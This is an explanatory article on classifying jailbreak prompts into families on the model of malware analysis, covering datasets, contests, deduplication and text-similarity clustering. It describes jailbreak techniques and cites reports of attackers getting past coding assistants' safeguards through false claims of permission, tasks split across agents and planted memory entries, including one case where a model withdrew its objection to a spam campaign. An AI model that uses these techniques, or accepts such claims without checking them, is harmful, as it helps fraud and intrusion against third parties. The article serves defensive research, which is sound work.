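# Classifying jailbreak techniques into families, as malware analysts do

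## Malware families, jailbreaks and the case for comparing them

Malware is software written to do harm, for instance by stealing passwords, encrypting files for ransom or taking over a computer to use in further attacks. Security companies collect malicious files by the million and sort them into families, groups of programs they judge to share an origin or a way of working. A jailbreak is an input written to make a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce output that its safeguards should prevent. Jailbreaks are also numerous, many resemble one another, and researchers have begun to sort them too. It is an open question how far the methods of malware analysis apply to jailbreaks, because jailbreaks are text rather than executable code.

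### Samples, families and variants

A sample is one collected item, which for a malware analyst means one file. Analysts usually identify a file by its hash, a short string of characters computed from the file's bytes. Changing one byte changes the hash, so two files that differ by a byte count as separate samples even when they behave identically.

Jurečková and Jureček (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Malware Family Evolution Using Rule-Based Drift Analysis*, define a malware family as a set of variants that come from a common code base or builder, a tool that assembles malicious programs to order. Attackers usually adapt code that already works, so variants keep the same core abilities but differ in how they hide, how they arrive and what they deliver. A family is different from a type, such as "worm" or "ransomware", which includes many unrelated families. *RawMal-TF* (2025), a dataset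 that labels malware by both type and family, gives the example of Emotet, which began as a program for stealing bank logins and later gained modules for spreading by itself. It kept its family name because analysts could still trace the code.

Mirai is among the best-documented malware families. It infects internet-connected routers, cameras and video recorders. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, by Antonakakis, April and colleagues, describes how it works. An infected device probes random internet addresses for other devices that accept remote logins. When it finds one, it tries ten username and password pairs from a built-in list of 62. If a pair works, the device reports the address to a server, and a separate program logs in and installs Mirai there. The infected devices can then flood a target with traffic on command. At its peak, the network had about 600,000 devices.

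On 30 September 2016 someone published Mirai's source code on a hacking forum. Competing operators adopted it, and within months there were dozens of variants. One added a new way to break into routers and caused an outage at Deutsche Telekom. Antonakakis and colleagues gathered 1,028 samples, which they recognised by a signature, a pattern that identifies members of a malware family. Their signature was any of the text strings from the published code. The samples were clearly related, but they differed in their details, with 48 different password lists and the addresses of 67 control domains among them.

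Telling the variants apart took more work. For *Tracking Mirai variants* (2018), Liu and Wang had over 32,000 samples by May 2018. Analysts usually named a variant after a word its author had left in one command line, which Liu and Wang found too coarse. They instead extracted each sample's settings, control server address, password list and supported attack methods. In one sample, command number 10 launched a different kind of attack than it does in the original Mirai, which analysts could not have told from the name alone.

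### Why analysts group samples

Malware analysts have little choice but to group files into families, because there are too many to examine one by one. Kaspersky detected an average of 500,000 malicious files a day in 2025, up 7% from the year before, according to its report *The number of the year* (2025). Most such files are altered copies of known programs. *Applying Graph Analysis for Unsupervised Fast Malware Fingerprinting* (2025) attributes the growth in malware to how easy it is to make, especially by repackaging existing malware. The Berbew family alone accounts for 174,481 files in *EMBER2024* (2025), a dataset for testing malware classifiers.

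van Liebergen, Caballero and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Dive into VirusTotal*, studied a year of submissions to VirusTotal, a service that runs each file through up to 70 antivirus engines. It received over a million new samples a day. Of the new samples, 62% were variants of known families that the researchers could label on first sight. If nearly all the files in a group belong to one family, an analyst can study a few of them and apply the findings to the rest. Splitting a family across several groups does little damage to this shortcut, but mixing two families in one group ruins it. The groups also yielded something that file-by-file scanning had missed: about 190,000 files that no engine had flagged sat in groups where most members were known to be malicious. Those files are probably malicious too, though the evidence is the company they keep.

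### Packing and polymorphism

Much of the variety among malicious files comes from disguise. A packer turns a program into another with the same function but different bytes, typically by compressing or encrypting the code and adding a small routine that restores it when the program runs. Malware authors pack the same program repeatedly, and each time they get a file with a new hash. Producing many different-looking files with the same function is called polymorphism. Some malware can do this by itself. For example, the body of Virlock, a ransomware virus that *RawMal-TF* lists, changes with each file it infects and each time it runs. *Microsoft Malware Classification Challenge* (2018) names polymorphism as a main reason antivirus companies face so many different files, and treats grouping them into families as a first step in analysis.

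Ul Haq, Chica and colleagues (2017), in *Malware Lineage in the Wild*, measured how much of the variety among malware samples disappears after unpacking. They unpacked 7,793 samples from ten families and counted two samples as the same version if their code contained the same set of functions (self-contained blocks of instructions). On average, there were 26 times as many samples as versions. The 1,354 samples in the Sytro family included only six versions.

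Unpacking works because a packed program generally has to restore its code before it can do anything. An analyst can run the file inside an isolated virtual machine and copy the memory once the code is restored. *MalTree* (Amalan, Smaragdakis and Viering, 2026) starts from such copies to compare 103,883 samples from 538 families. Metamorphism is harder to undo because the malware rewrites the structure of its own code while keeping the function, so there is no single original to recover.

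### What a jailbreak is

Companies train their models to refuse certain requests and often add filters around them. MITRE's *LLM Jailbreak*, an entry in a catalogue of attack techniques that security teams use, describes a jailbreak as a way to make a model ignore, circumvent or override these safeguards. MITRE also counts attacks that alter the model's weights as jailbreaks. Those leave no text to sort, so the comparison with malware families is limited to attacks that work through input alone. A sample is the text of one such attack.

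Willison (2024), the software developer who named prompt injection, has complained that people often confuse it with jailbreaking. He defines a jailbreak as an attack on the safety filters built into a model, and prompt injection as an attack on an application that combines its developer's trusted instructions with untrusted material. In prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in something the model will read. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it. Recruiting systems approve CVs routinely, so the output need not be prohibited, and the harm comes from the applicant having given the order. The two attacks can overlap, since planted text may contain a jailbreak.

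Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, divide a jailbreak into two parts. The exploit is the part that gets past the safeguards, and the payload is the harmful request that it carries. They write the whole prompt as

*x = e ∥ p*

where *e* is the exploit, *p* the payload and ∥ means that one follows the other. If the same *e* works with many different payloads, it is a universal jailbreak. The division matters for sorting. Two prompts that carry different requests behind the same exploit are close relatives, whereas two prompts that ask for the same thing by different means may have nothing in common except the topic. Some attackers, though, weave the request so tightly into the approach that no clean cut exists. Piet and colleagues left such single-purpose attacks out of their dataset because they cost more to make and nobody can reuse them. They believe that most jailbreaks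 in circulation are universal, which is a judgement and not a count.

Jailbreaks take five main forms. In role-play, the attacker asks the model to adopt a character or continue a story in which the prohibited answer would seem to belong. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), which sorts attacks into seven families, found impersonation and fiction in 51% of the attack dialogues from one organised contest. Persuasion gives the model reasons to make an exception, such as a claim of authority or need. Encoding puts the request into a cipher, an unusual format or a little-used language, which safety training may not cover. Many-turn escalation starts with harmless questions and gradually moves towards the prohibited one. Machine-optimised strings come from a program that searches for characters, often meaningless to people, that make a refusal less likely. An attacker can combine several of these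 methods.

### The case for the comparison

Jailbreaks spread by copying, much as Mirai did after its source code was released. From early 2023 to 2024, the website JailbreakChat collected universal jailbreaks that users uploaded and voted on. Each was a template with a slot for the user's payload. MITRE also notes that people publish prompts that work and that attackers revise a prompt until it succeeds. Malware variants arise the same way, through copying and small revisions. This process should fill jailbreak collections with near-duplicates that a measure of text similarity could group.

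Piet and colleagues compare jailbreak detectors to antivirus software, which has to stop known attacks and ideally some new ones. They trained a detector on the first month of a ten-month collection from 2023 and then left it unchanged. Over the following nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. Researchers had already seen a similar decline in malware detectors. Blocking known phrases works even less well. David C advises against it for prompt injection because an attacker can reword the same instruction in endless ways, and the same objection applies to jailbreaks. If defenders could recognise a jailbreak's family however it was worded, work on a few samples would protect against many, as it does in malware analysis.

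This evidence covers 2023, when people wrote most jailbreaks by hand and shared them on public sites. Programs now generate attacks at scale, some by automating what human attackers used to do. Collections could end up with even more variants of each idea, or the variants could share so little wording that a family becomes hard to recognize.

### Reasons for doubt

Compiled programs keep traces of their ancestry that text may lack. Amalan and colleagues compared Mirai with MooBot, a botnet program that other researchers had identified as a Mirai derivative. The full lists of functions that the two programs export and import had an overlap of only 0.04, on a scale where 1 means identical lists, largely because MooBot's makers had built it with a different standard library. Yet MooBot still contained 14 of 37 function names from Mirai's code for attacking, scanning and shutting down rivals.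 A programmer working independently would be unlikely to pick the same 14 names. A jailbreak has no underlying code to compare, only its wording. A copied template may carry over an odd phrase or a spelling mistake that shows where it came from, but someone who rewrites the idea from memory leaves no such trace.

Rewording also separates origin from method, which usually go together in malware. Programs built from the same code tend to share both, so an analyst who establishes one has good grounds for assuming the other. With jailbreaks, two strangers can each think of hiding a request in a story, and their prompts will work alike without a common source. A template and its thorough paraphrase do have a common source, but they may not share a single sentence. An analyst who calls either pair a family has to decide whether the word means a shared origin or a shared method.

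Packing preserves a program's function by design, but a paraphrased jailbreak may read the same to a person and still fail to get past a model's safeguards. If that happens often, many apparent variants of a successful jailbreak are harmless, and sorting a collection by meaning would group working attacks with failed ones. It might also mean that a jailbreak's success depends more on its exact wording than on its idea, in which case looking for specific strings is a more reasonable defense than it seems.

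Whether a jailbreak succeeds also depends on the model. MITRE observes that attackers may write a prompt for a specific model or model family, and that providers keep strengthening their safeguards as new prompts appear. Malware also depends on its platform. Mirai's operators compile the same source code separately for each type of processor, and a file built for one will not run on another, but an analyst can tell from the file which processor it was built for. The text of a jailbreak seldom reveals which models it works on, and a jailbreak can stop working from one day to the next because the provider has made a change that users can't see. A description of what a jailbreak does is therefore incomplete without the model's name and version.

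Security engineers tend to compare prompt injection to SQL injection, and David C argues that this analogy can mislead them. In SQL injection, an older attack, text typed into a web form runs as a command on a database. Databases can prevent this by keeping commands and data strictly apart. A language model only predicts the next piece of text from everything before it and makes no such distinction, so engineers who rely on the analogy may expect a fix that does not exist. Comparing jailbreaks to malware could create a similar false hope, for example that some equivalent of unpacking will reduce a jailbreak to a fixed original.

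Malware families are less orderly than the comparison with jailbreaks can make them sound. Liu and Wang wrote that the industry had no standard for classifying variants, and Amalan and colleagues point out that malware authors often take code from several sources, which a family tree with one parent per branch cannot represent. Bashlite, an older botnet program, shares Mirai's functions for scanning and for shutting down rivals but none of its attack code, which is closer to borrowing a part than to belonging to the same family. Jailbreaks that combine a role-play from one template with an encoding trick from another would pose the same problem, which malware analysts have had to work with for years.

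## Deciding what to classify and collecting samples

The right way to group jailbreaks depends on what the groups are for. A detector has to act before the model answers, so someone building one needs groups whose members share something recognisable in the text. Failed attempts can stay in the collection, since blocking them does no harm. Piet and colleagues accept either verdict from their detector on a jailbreak that does not work.

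Measuring how thoroughly a model has been tested requires grouping attacks by technique and including the rare ones. In *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge", a kind of survey), Damianakis and Psounis (2026) sorted prompt injections into six classes by how the attacker builds the text. Several benchmarks commonly used to test defences for AI agents (models that act through software tools) contain only two to four of these classes. Adding more prompts from the same classes would not cover the missing ones.

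Incident reports have to cover more than the prompt. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) used MITRE ATT&CK, a database of cyberattackers' tactics and techniques, to classify real attacks that Anthropic had investigated over a year. In such a scheme, the jailbreak is at most one step in a longer operation. Damianakis and Psounis also examined 13 publicly disclosed prompt injections. Many were plainly worded and relied on how they were delivered, for instance in a comment that a web page does not display. Damianakis and Psounis deliberately left delivery out of their classes, which suits a study of test coverage but not an incident report.

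### Choosing the unit

Malware analysts seldom have to decide what counts as one sample, because malware comes in separate files. A jailbreak sample could be a prompt, a template, a conversation or the algorithm that produced the attack, and the choice considerably changes the size of a collection. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) describes HackAPrompt, a public contest that asked entrants for files with up to ten prompts each. The contest's submissions dataset contains 58,257 prompts in 7,332 files.

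The template is usually a better unit than the full prompt for sorting by technique. Prompts that differ only in their payload share a template, much as differently packed files can share the same code. But many attacks have no separable template. Damianakis and Psounis merged 20 public datasets into a corpus of 444,498 distinct attack instructions and could extract only 63,529 distinct templates. They kept the rest as whole texts.

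Escalation over many turns is visible only in the full conversation. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) takes the last turn of each attack in a multi-turn benchmark, uses the resulting 2,622 prompts as single-turn attacks and sorts them by topic of harm. Grouping these prompts by technique would miss the escalation. *Guarding the Guardrails* keeps the whole dialogue and marks every technique that occurs in it. Damianakis and Psounis label each turn separately and treat the order of the turns as part of the delivery.

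Research papers often classify jailbreaks by the algorithm that produces them. In another survey titled *SoK*, Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025) reviewed 272 papers and labelled methods by how they find an attack, for example by genetic search or by having one model rewrite prompts for another. Damianakis and Psounis classify the resulting text instead, so a meaningless string goes in the same class whichever program found it. Malware analysts face the same choice with packers. Unrelated families can use the same packer, so analysts learn little from its name about the malware inside. An algorithm that rewrites prompts can likewise produce role-play in one run and a false claim of authority in the next, which is a good reason to record the algorithm beside the text and not to use it as the family.

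### What happens if the payload stays in

Most programs that group texts begin with an embedding, a list of numbers that a model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. *The Art of the Jailbreak* (2026) uses embeddings to group harmful requests with no jailbreak attached, and the 14 resulting clusters broadly matched a hand-made list of cyberattack topics. Requests alone can therefore produce tidy groups, and an analyst who left them in the samples could easily mistake groups of topics for families of jailbreak techniques.

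ASB, a benchmark for attacks on agents, places each of 400 requests in five templates, which makes 2,000 prompts. An analyst interested in technique would want five groups, one per template, but an encoder that represents meaning could produce 400, one per request. Damianakis and Psounis avoided this problem by replacing every payload with a placeholder before computing embeddings. They also instructed the encoder to represent a text's rhetorical strategy rather than its topic.

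Removing the payload left some traces of the request. The ASB templates still named software tools, and each tool name matched one request. Removal also left differences in house style between benchmarks, which caused more trouble. Template pairs from different benchmarks that used exactly the same techniques landed in the same cluster only 0.3% of the time, compared with 15% for random pairs.

A payload that never varies causes the opposite problem. Most HackAPrompt challenges asked for the same harmless sentence, "I have been PWNED", so unrelated attacks share a phrase that a detector could learn to look for. *Detecting Prompt Injection Attacks Against Application Using Classifiers* (2025) avoids this by replacing the keyword with random strings of four to eight letters and digits. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) subtracts the effect of the request by comparing a model's internal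 activity on the same request with and without a jailbreak. The differences cluster by type of jailbreak.

### Preparing the samples

Preparation starts with separating the exploit from the payload. Piet and colleagues gave a language model a few worked examples and asked it to return the prompt with a placeholder in place of the payload, along with a copy of the payload. If one answer was wrong, they could often recover the template from the other. The method was 95% accurate, so a collection of 10,000 would still contain about 500 errors. They then inserted ten other harmful requests into each suspected template and checked whether a model answered them. With long or single-purpose prompts, the model often ignored the new request and answered the original one, which suggested that the split had failed or that no reusable exploit existed.

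If the attacker has enciphered the payload, the analyst has to decode it before the separation, because neither a person nor a program can find the boundary in text they cannot read. Damianakis and Psounis have annotators decode hidden text first for the same reason. The analyst should note the encoding before undoing it, since it may be the technique that made the attack work. Normalising the text, for example by standardising spaces and letter forms, can also remove part of the attack, such as invisible characters that reach the model. It is safest to keep the original text beside the cleaned version.

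Merging exact copies can make a collection much smaller. Damianakis and Psounis began with 868,374 records and removed 423,876 exact duplicates (48.8%). One dataset, TaskTracker, went from 321,888 rows to 4,190 distinct instructions. They compared texts byte for byte, so two prompts that differed by a single space were both kept. This left many near copies, above all in LLMail-Inject, a contest to fool a simulated email assistant. LLMail-Inject supplied 58,866 of the 63,529 templates, and they analysed it separately because its near-duplicates would have dominated every count.

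The number of copies and their sources also show how far an attack has spread, so a merged record should keep both. Damianakis and Psounis kept every source for the 556 templates that appeared in several datasets, out of 4,663 from outside LLMail-Inject. Nearly all of the 556 were in both TaskTracker and a related benchmark, and without the source records the copies would have looked like independent evidence for the same technique.

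The last step is to record the date, the source and the target model, some of which large collections often omit. JailbreakDB, which Hong and colleagues assembled while reviewing the literature, holds 445,752 jailbreak prompts from 48 sources. Its five columns contain the system prompt, the user's prompt, whether the prompt is a jailbreak, its source, and whether it uses an evasion technique or is a bare harmful request. The last column is very useful for sorting, but no column records the date or the target model. The corpus of Damianakis and Psounis also lacks both fields. Analysts need dates to tell which of two similar templates came first, and a record of success means little if the target model is unknown. Recording the number of attempts also helps, because Schulhoff and colleagues found at least 6,000 prompts that worked only some of the time.

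These steps resemble unpacking, except that the disguise on a jailbreak may be the exploit itself. If a request succeeds only because it is in cipher, decoding it leaves a plain harmful request that the model would refuse. Analysts can also check unpacking, because the restored code has to run. The nearest equivalent for jailbreaks is the substitution test that Piet and colleagues used, and its result depends on which model answers.

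### Community sites and chat logs

Community sites mostly contain what people think is worth sharing, and much of that is not a jailbreak in the sense a classifier needs. For their JailbreaksOverTime dataset, Piet and colleagues took 3,219 supposed jailbreaks that other researchers had gathered from Reddit, Discord and two prompt-sharing sites. Removing duplicates left 2,674, of which 1,036 were single-purpose role-plays from one site, often long stories meant to draw out explicit content. Only 938, about a third, were universal jailbreaks, and all but 72 of those had no payload. The rest included bare harmful requests, harmless prompts and instructions for using a prompt. An analyst who trusted the original labels would have found a large role-play family, largely because of what one site's users enjoyed writing.

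Logs of ordinary conversations show what people type, but jailbreaks are rare in them. Piet and colleagues ran prompts from part of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, through a small model and used a filter to flag those that drew harmful answers. They read the 1,200 flagged prompts and found 54 jailbreaks, compared with 19,650 prompts they kept as benign. The search could find only attacks that worked on the small model and set off the filter, so the true number is probably higher.

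### Public contests

Contests produce far more attacks, and their rules affect what people write. HackAPrompt ran in May and June 2023 and drew over 2,800 participants, who wrote more than 600,000 prompts. Most of these were prompt injections, because entrants had to override an application's instructions. The score for a successful prompt rose with the difficulty of the challenge, fell with the prompt's length and doubled if the target was ChatGPT. In the organisers' example, a 500-token prompt (a token is a word or part of one) that beats ChatGPT on a challenge of difficulty 3 earns

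*2 × 3 × (10,000 − 500) = 57,000*

points. The organisers had expected GPT-3 to be the most popular target, since it was the default choice. Entrants aimed only about 56,000 of some 560,000 practice prompts at it and preferred ChatGPT, which carried the bonus, and Flan-T5, which had its own cash prize.

The rules disqualified an answer if the model kept writing after the required phrase, as ChatGPT tended to do. One team got around this by padding its prompt with thousands of tokens until the model had room for only a few more. Schulhoff and colleagues call this technique context overflow and list it among their attack types. It is much less useful to an attacker who doesn't mind extra text.

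Whether a collection keeps failed prompts also matters. In HackAPrompt's practice area, 7.7% of prompts succeeded, compared with 83.2% of those that entrants submitted for scoring. The practice data show how people search for an attack, while the submissions contain the prompts they were satisfied with. The organisers published everything as collected, and they acknowledge that both sets include repeated entries and random characters.

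Gray Swan, a security company, runs much larger contests. According to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, it has held 19 since September 2024, with 8.5 million conversations. In the November 2026 round, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, and 2.8% succeeded. Only 1,179 of them produced all 157,308 successes, an average of 133 each, so a few people's favourite templates could easily be mistaken for common techniques. Success rates also ranged from 0.3% on the hardest model to 11.4% on the easiest, so weak models probably contributed a disproportionate share of the working attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), which draws on an earlier contest, limits this effect by keeping at most nine successful attacks for each pairing of a model and a prohibited behaviour. This makes the test set fairer but removes the evidence of which attacks were most common.

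Smaller contests yield narrower samples. *Guarding the Guardrails* bases its seven families on dialogues from 48 students at one university, who attacked a single small model in two-hour sessions.

### Logs recovered from attackers

Coding assistants such as Claude Code and Cursor log the user's prompts on the machine where they run. *Keep going bro, you've got this*, published in August 2026 by Cisco's threat research group Talos, analyses logs that attackers left behind. Talos saw no sophisticated encoding. Most of the time the attacker claimed to have permission, and the model complied. Claims to own the target equipment were among the most common, and many attackers called their work a security contest or a bug bounty, a scheme in which companies pay people to report flaws.

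One operator was building a system to send bulk email to tens of millions of addresses. The model objected that the recipients had never signed up and that the messages were close to phishing. The operator replied that the addresses belonged to former users of the operator's own site. This reply was the exploit, and it read like an ordinary sentence in a business discussion. The model accepted it without checking it, withdrew its objection and came up with an innocent explanation for file names that pointed to other companies.

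Other attackers spread the work out so that no single prompt looked harmful. Hephaestus, a toolkit for breaking into computer systems, divided each operation among more than a dozen AI agents, described their tasks in neutral words, and gave none of them the full objective. A fraud operator wrote into the assistant's permanent memory that all targets were approved in advance, which affected every later session. A log of one conversation might not show either method.

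Talos's evidence has its own biases. It comes from people careless enough to leave logs behind, and it covers hacking and fraud, where a request for code can have a legitimate purpose. A claim of permission might not work for a request about chemical weapons. "Most of the time" also can't be compared with the percentages from a contest. Models sometimes resisted, and when one refused to look for flaws in an app, the attacker switched to a model without safeguards. That attack succeeded without a jailbreak, so it provided no sample to collect.

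Claims of permission are also hard to label. The same sentence is a jailbreak if it is false and useful context if it is true, and an analyst cannot tell which from the text alone. Talos could not always tell whether someone was a criminal or a professional tester working for a client.

### What papers alone would miss

Researchers tend to publish attacks that they can describe as new and repeat on a standard set of requests. *Compositional Jailbreaking* (2026), for example, tests its techniques on a stock list of 520 harmful requests. Using a standard set makes experiments comparable, but it leaves out attacks that depend on a long project or an assistant's memory. A taxonomy built on papers would probably include claims of authority, which researchers have studied as a form of persuasion, but show little about how common they are.

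It could also define a technique too narrowly. Hong and colleagues have a category for decomposition, in which the attacker splits a request into innocent parts and the model reassembles them. The attackers in Talos's logs split their projects across sessions and files, and the finished tool was assembled outside any one conversation. An analyst looking for a prompt that contains all the pieces would not find one.

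Expert testers use yet another mix of techniques. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) uses 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced testers attacking deployed safeguards, and 19 of the 28 rely on ciphers. This is consistent with Talos, because attackers have no reason to use a cipher if a false claim works, while testers who face stronger safeguards may need one. Damianakis and Psounis found a similar difference in prompt injection. Obfuscation, which includes ciphers and rewording, appeared in 69% of the LLMail-Inject templates they sampled, where people were attacking live defences, but in only 5% of templates from the other datasets. Fake system messages and similar forgeries appeared in 76% of the LLMail-Inject templates and 35% of the others, yet only eight of the 29 earlier classification schemes they compared had a category for them.

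### The same problems in malware feeds

Malware analysts get many of their samples from feeds, which are continuous supplies of new files from services such as VirusTotal. A feed depends on what people choose to upload, just as a jailbreak site depends on what people choose to post. Prolific families also take up a disproportionate share of the samples. Berbew has many files in *EMBER2024*, and LLMail-Inject similarly has many near-duplicates. In both cases, the count reflects how easy it is to make another copy more than how much harm the family does.

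Both kinds of collection also depend on what gets detected. Malware that nobody suspects is less likely to reach an analyst, and the WildChat search could not find a jailbreak if the filter didn't flag its output. Grouping helped van Liebergen and colleagues find probable malware that antivirus engines had missed. It might also help find missed jailbreaks, but only if the collection includes prompts that nobody has yet labelled as attacks.

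An analyst can often run a malware file years later on a suitable virtual machine, but a jailbreak test may be impossible to repeat once the provider has changed or withdrawn the chatbot's model. If the collector did not save the response, there may then be no way to recover it.

Jailbreak samples are also harder to access than malware samples. VirusTotal pools files from many contributors, while the largest sets of jailbreaks and prompt injections stay with the companies that collected them. In Gandalf, an online game by the security company Lakera, players try to trick a model into revealing a password. Its full logs contain over 40 million submissions, but Damianakis and Psounis could not include them. Gray Swan keeps its benchmark prompts private so that they do not end up in training data, but this prevents outsiders from checking whether the families fit the attacks.

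## Grouping attacks by the similarity of their text

Once an analyst has separated the exploits from their payloads, the easiest way to sort the exploits is to compare their wording. Malware analysts likewise compare the contents of files before running any of them. Each of their similarity measures can match files despite some kinds of edits but not others.

### How malware analysts measure similarity

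Changing one byte of a malware sample gives it a different exact hash, but a fuzzy hash tolerates small changes. *SIREN* (2025), which describes a system for recognising programs on supercomputers, explains how a popular fuzzy hash called ssdeep works. It cuts a file into chunks at points that depend on the content, computes a short hash for each chunk and joins the results into one string. If someone inserts a few bytes, only the chunks around the insertion change, because the later cuts still fall at the same points in the content. To compare two files, ssdeep counts the edits needed to turn one string into the other and converts the count into a score from 0 (no similarity) to 100 (effectively identical).

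Small edits spread throughout a file defeat ssdeep, which accepts a match only if the two files' hashes share a run of seven characters. *On the Robustness of Malware Detectors to Adversarial Samples* (2024) points out that an attacker can break up every such run by replacing scattered instructions with equivalents of the same length, without changing how the program works.

TLSH, from the security company Trend Micro, counts short byte patterns across the whole file, so scattered edits change the hash only slightly. *Enhancing Malware Fingerprinting through Analysis of Evasive Techniques* (2025) says it is the most widely adopted fuzzy hash because it is fast and handles large collections. Its scale is the reverse of ssdeep's, with 0 for an exact match and larger numbers for greater difference. VirusTotal uses both hashes, according to *Half-Moon Cookie* (2026). Neither helps much against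 packing, and *Comparative Analysis of Hash-based Malware Clustering via K-Means* (2025) concludes that no fuzzy hash deals effectively with evasion.

Analysts can also count byte n-grams, which are sequences of *n* consecutive bytes. Basole and Stamp (2021), in *Cluster Analysis of Malware Family Relationships*, took 1,000 samples from each of 20 families and described each file by the frequencies of the 20 most common two-byte sequences. Moving a block of code within a file barely changes these counts, but packing the file does change them, because compressed or encrypted bytes look much the same whatever program they came from.

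Matching functions requires more preparation but still works after more editing. Ul Haq and colleagues unpacked each program, converted its functions to a standard form that removes the effects of reordered instructions and meaningless padding, and computed an exact hash for each function. If a malware author adds an error check to one function, only that function's hash changes. Recompiling the program with a different compiler or settings can defeat the method because it changes the instructions inside many functions. The method also depends on recovering the functions, and in tests on programs packed with 18 different packers, Ul Haq and colleagues recovered at most 81% of them.

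They chose hashes partly for speed. An existing tool that compares what two programs do took between 30 minutes and an hour per pair. At that rate, comparing every pair would have taken over six months for their smallest family (113 samples) and over 650 years for their largest (4,000 samples). With hashes, a program can look up every file that contains a given function without comparing files in pairs.

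### From distances to groups

Clustering turns the similarity scores between pairs of samples into groups. The simplest method is to choose a threshold, link every pair that scores above it and treat each connected set as a group. A high threshold yields many small groups of near copies. Lowering it merges these groups, eventually joining samples that have little in common. If A resembles B and B resembles C, all three end up in one group even if A and C are quite different. Because mixing families is worse than splitting them, a strict threshold is usually safer.

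K-means needs no threshold, but the analyst has to choose the number of groups, *K*, in advance. The program picks *K* centre points, assigns each sample to the nearest one and moves each centre to the average of its samples. It repeats the last two steps until little changes. The result depends on where the centres start, so analysts usually run the program several times.

Basole and Stamp ran k-means with *K* = 2 on each of the 190 pairs of their families. The algorithm separated Adload from Winwebsec almost perfectly, with a score of 0.95, where 1 is complete agreement with the family labels and 0 is chance. Adload and BHO scored 0.01. When they clustered all 20 families together, adding groups stopped improving the results well before *K* reached 10. Two-byte counts evidently miss much of what distinguishes one family from another, and an analyst without labels might have concluded that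 there were only five or six families.

### The same measures on text

Edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, counts the single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. Dividing this count by the length of the longer text and subtracting the result from 1 gives a similarity between 0 and 1. Typing errors and changed names have little effect on the score, but it is sensitive to order. Moving a paragraph from the top of a prompt to the bottom counts as deleting it in one place and inserting it in the other.

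Overlap of word sequences, the text counterpart of byte n-grams, is much less sensitive to order. An analyst lists every run of, say, three consecutive words in each text and computes the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of shared items divided by the number of different items in both lists together:

*J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|*

Here are three invented templates for a cookery assistant, with DISH marking the slot that the user fills:

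- A: "You are a retired ship's cook who answers every question about DISH as if writing a letter home to an old friend"
- B: "You are a retired army cook who answers every question about DISH as if writing a letter home to an absent friend"
- C: "Play an elderly galley chef and treat each request for DISH like a note he might send ashore to an old companion"

Each template has 22 words and therefore 20 three-word sequences. B differs from A in two words. Changing "ship's" alters the three sequences that contain it, and changing "old", the next-to-last word, alters two. The other 15 are the same, and the two templates have 25 different sequences between them, so *J* = 15/25 = 0.6. C is a paraphrase of A, but the only sequence they share is "to an old", so *J* = 1/39, or about 0.03. A threshold of 0.5 would group A and B together and leave C out. Lowering it enough to include C would also include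 any unrelated template that shared one stock phrase.

Prompt length also affects *J*. Changing one word in the middle of a 400-word prompt leaves *J* at about 0.98, while the same change in a 12-word prompt lowers it to 0.54. A threshold that works well for long role-play templates will therefore split up short attacks, such as the one-sentence claims of permission in Talos's logs.

Fuzzy hashing also works on text. Nilsimsa was originally a tool for recognising near-duplicate spam, and *Improving the Identification of Real-world Malware's DNS Covert Channels* (2025) uses it to find data hidden in domain names. Nilsimsa slides a five-character window along the text, counts three-character combinations and reduces the counts to 256 bits. Similar messages share most of those bits. This is useful for large collections, since comparing every pair of the LLMail-Inject templates would take about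 1.7 billion comparisons. However, it catches copies with small changes and would miss C.

Of these measures, only embeddings are meant to capture meaning, and a good embedding should place C close to A. But an embedding also reflects the story around the trick, so an attacker can still move a prompt away from others in its family by keeping the trick and changing the story.

### Shared prompts and edit distance

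Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) used edit distance in *Do Anything Now* to group jailbreaks shared online. They collected 15,140 prompts from 14 sources, including Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites, covering December 2022 to December 2023. People on these platforms had marked 1,405 of the prompts as jailbreaks. Three people checked a random sample of 200 jailbreaks and 200 ordinary prompts, and agreed almost perfectly on which were jailbreaks.

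Shen and colleagues then computed the similarity of every pair of jailbreaks, nearly a million pairs in all. They linked two prompts if they scored above 0.5, a threshold chosen after looking at the distribution of scores. This kept about 4,500 links, or 0.457% of those possible. They then grouped the prompts with the Louvain algorithm, which looks for sets of prompts with many more links among themselves than chance would produce. This can break up the chains that simple linking creates.

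The algorithm found 131 groups, called communities. Three other algorithms found between 127 and 140 in the same network, so the number depended little on the choice of algorithm. The threshold probably mattered more, because it determined which links the network contained.

About nine in ten communities had fewer than nine prompts. On average, these small communities appeared on two sources, came from two user accounts and lasted 42 days, while larger ones appeared on seven sources, came from 24 accounts and lasted 208 days. Shen and colleagues suggest that people copy and adapt a prompt when it works and drop it when it doesn't. If so, a community's size roughly indicates how well its prompts work, although a prompt could also spread because it was entertaining.

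The researchers studied the 11 communities with nine or more prompts in detail and named each one after reading it. "Basic" contains the original DAN ("do anything now") prompt, which asks ChatGPT to play a character free of its rules, along with close variants. "Advanced" combines a pretend developer mode with several other tricks, and its prompts are about twice as long. The communities are groups of related templates more than of techniques. "Dan" is among the ten most characteristic words of four different communities, so grouping by edit distance separated prompts that use the same persona. It also put several techniques together in "Advanced".

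Prompts from the small communities worked nearly as well as those from the large ones. On the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, prompts from the 11 large communities had an average attack success rate of 68.5%, while a sample of 129 other prompts averaged 64.4%. Sixteen of those 129 succeeded more than 95% of the time, and an analyst who studied only the large communities would have missed them.

Shen and colleagues also computed embeddings of whole prompts. Most jailbreaks had embeddings close to those of ordinary prompts for games and stories, which also ask the model to play a character. The embeddings are therefore a poor way to tell jailbreaks from harmless role-play, though they might still help sort prompts already known to be jailbreaks.

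The study covers a single year in which people mostly shared long, hand-written templates, averaging 555 tokens. Edit distance works well on such templates but would do much worse on a collection in which every attack had its own wording.

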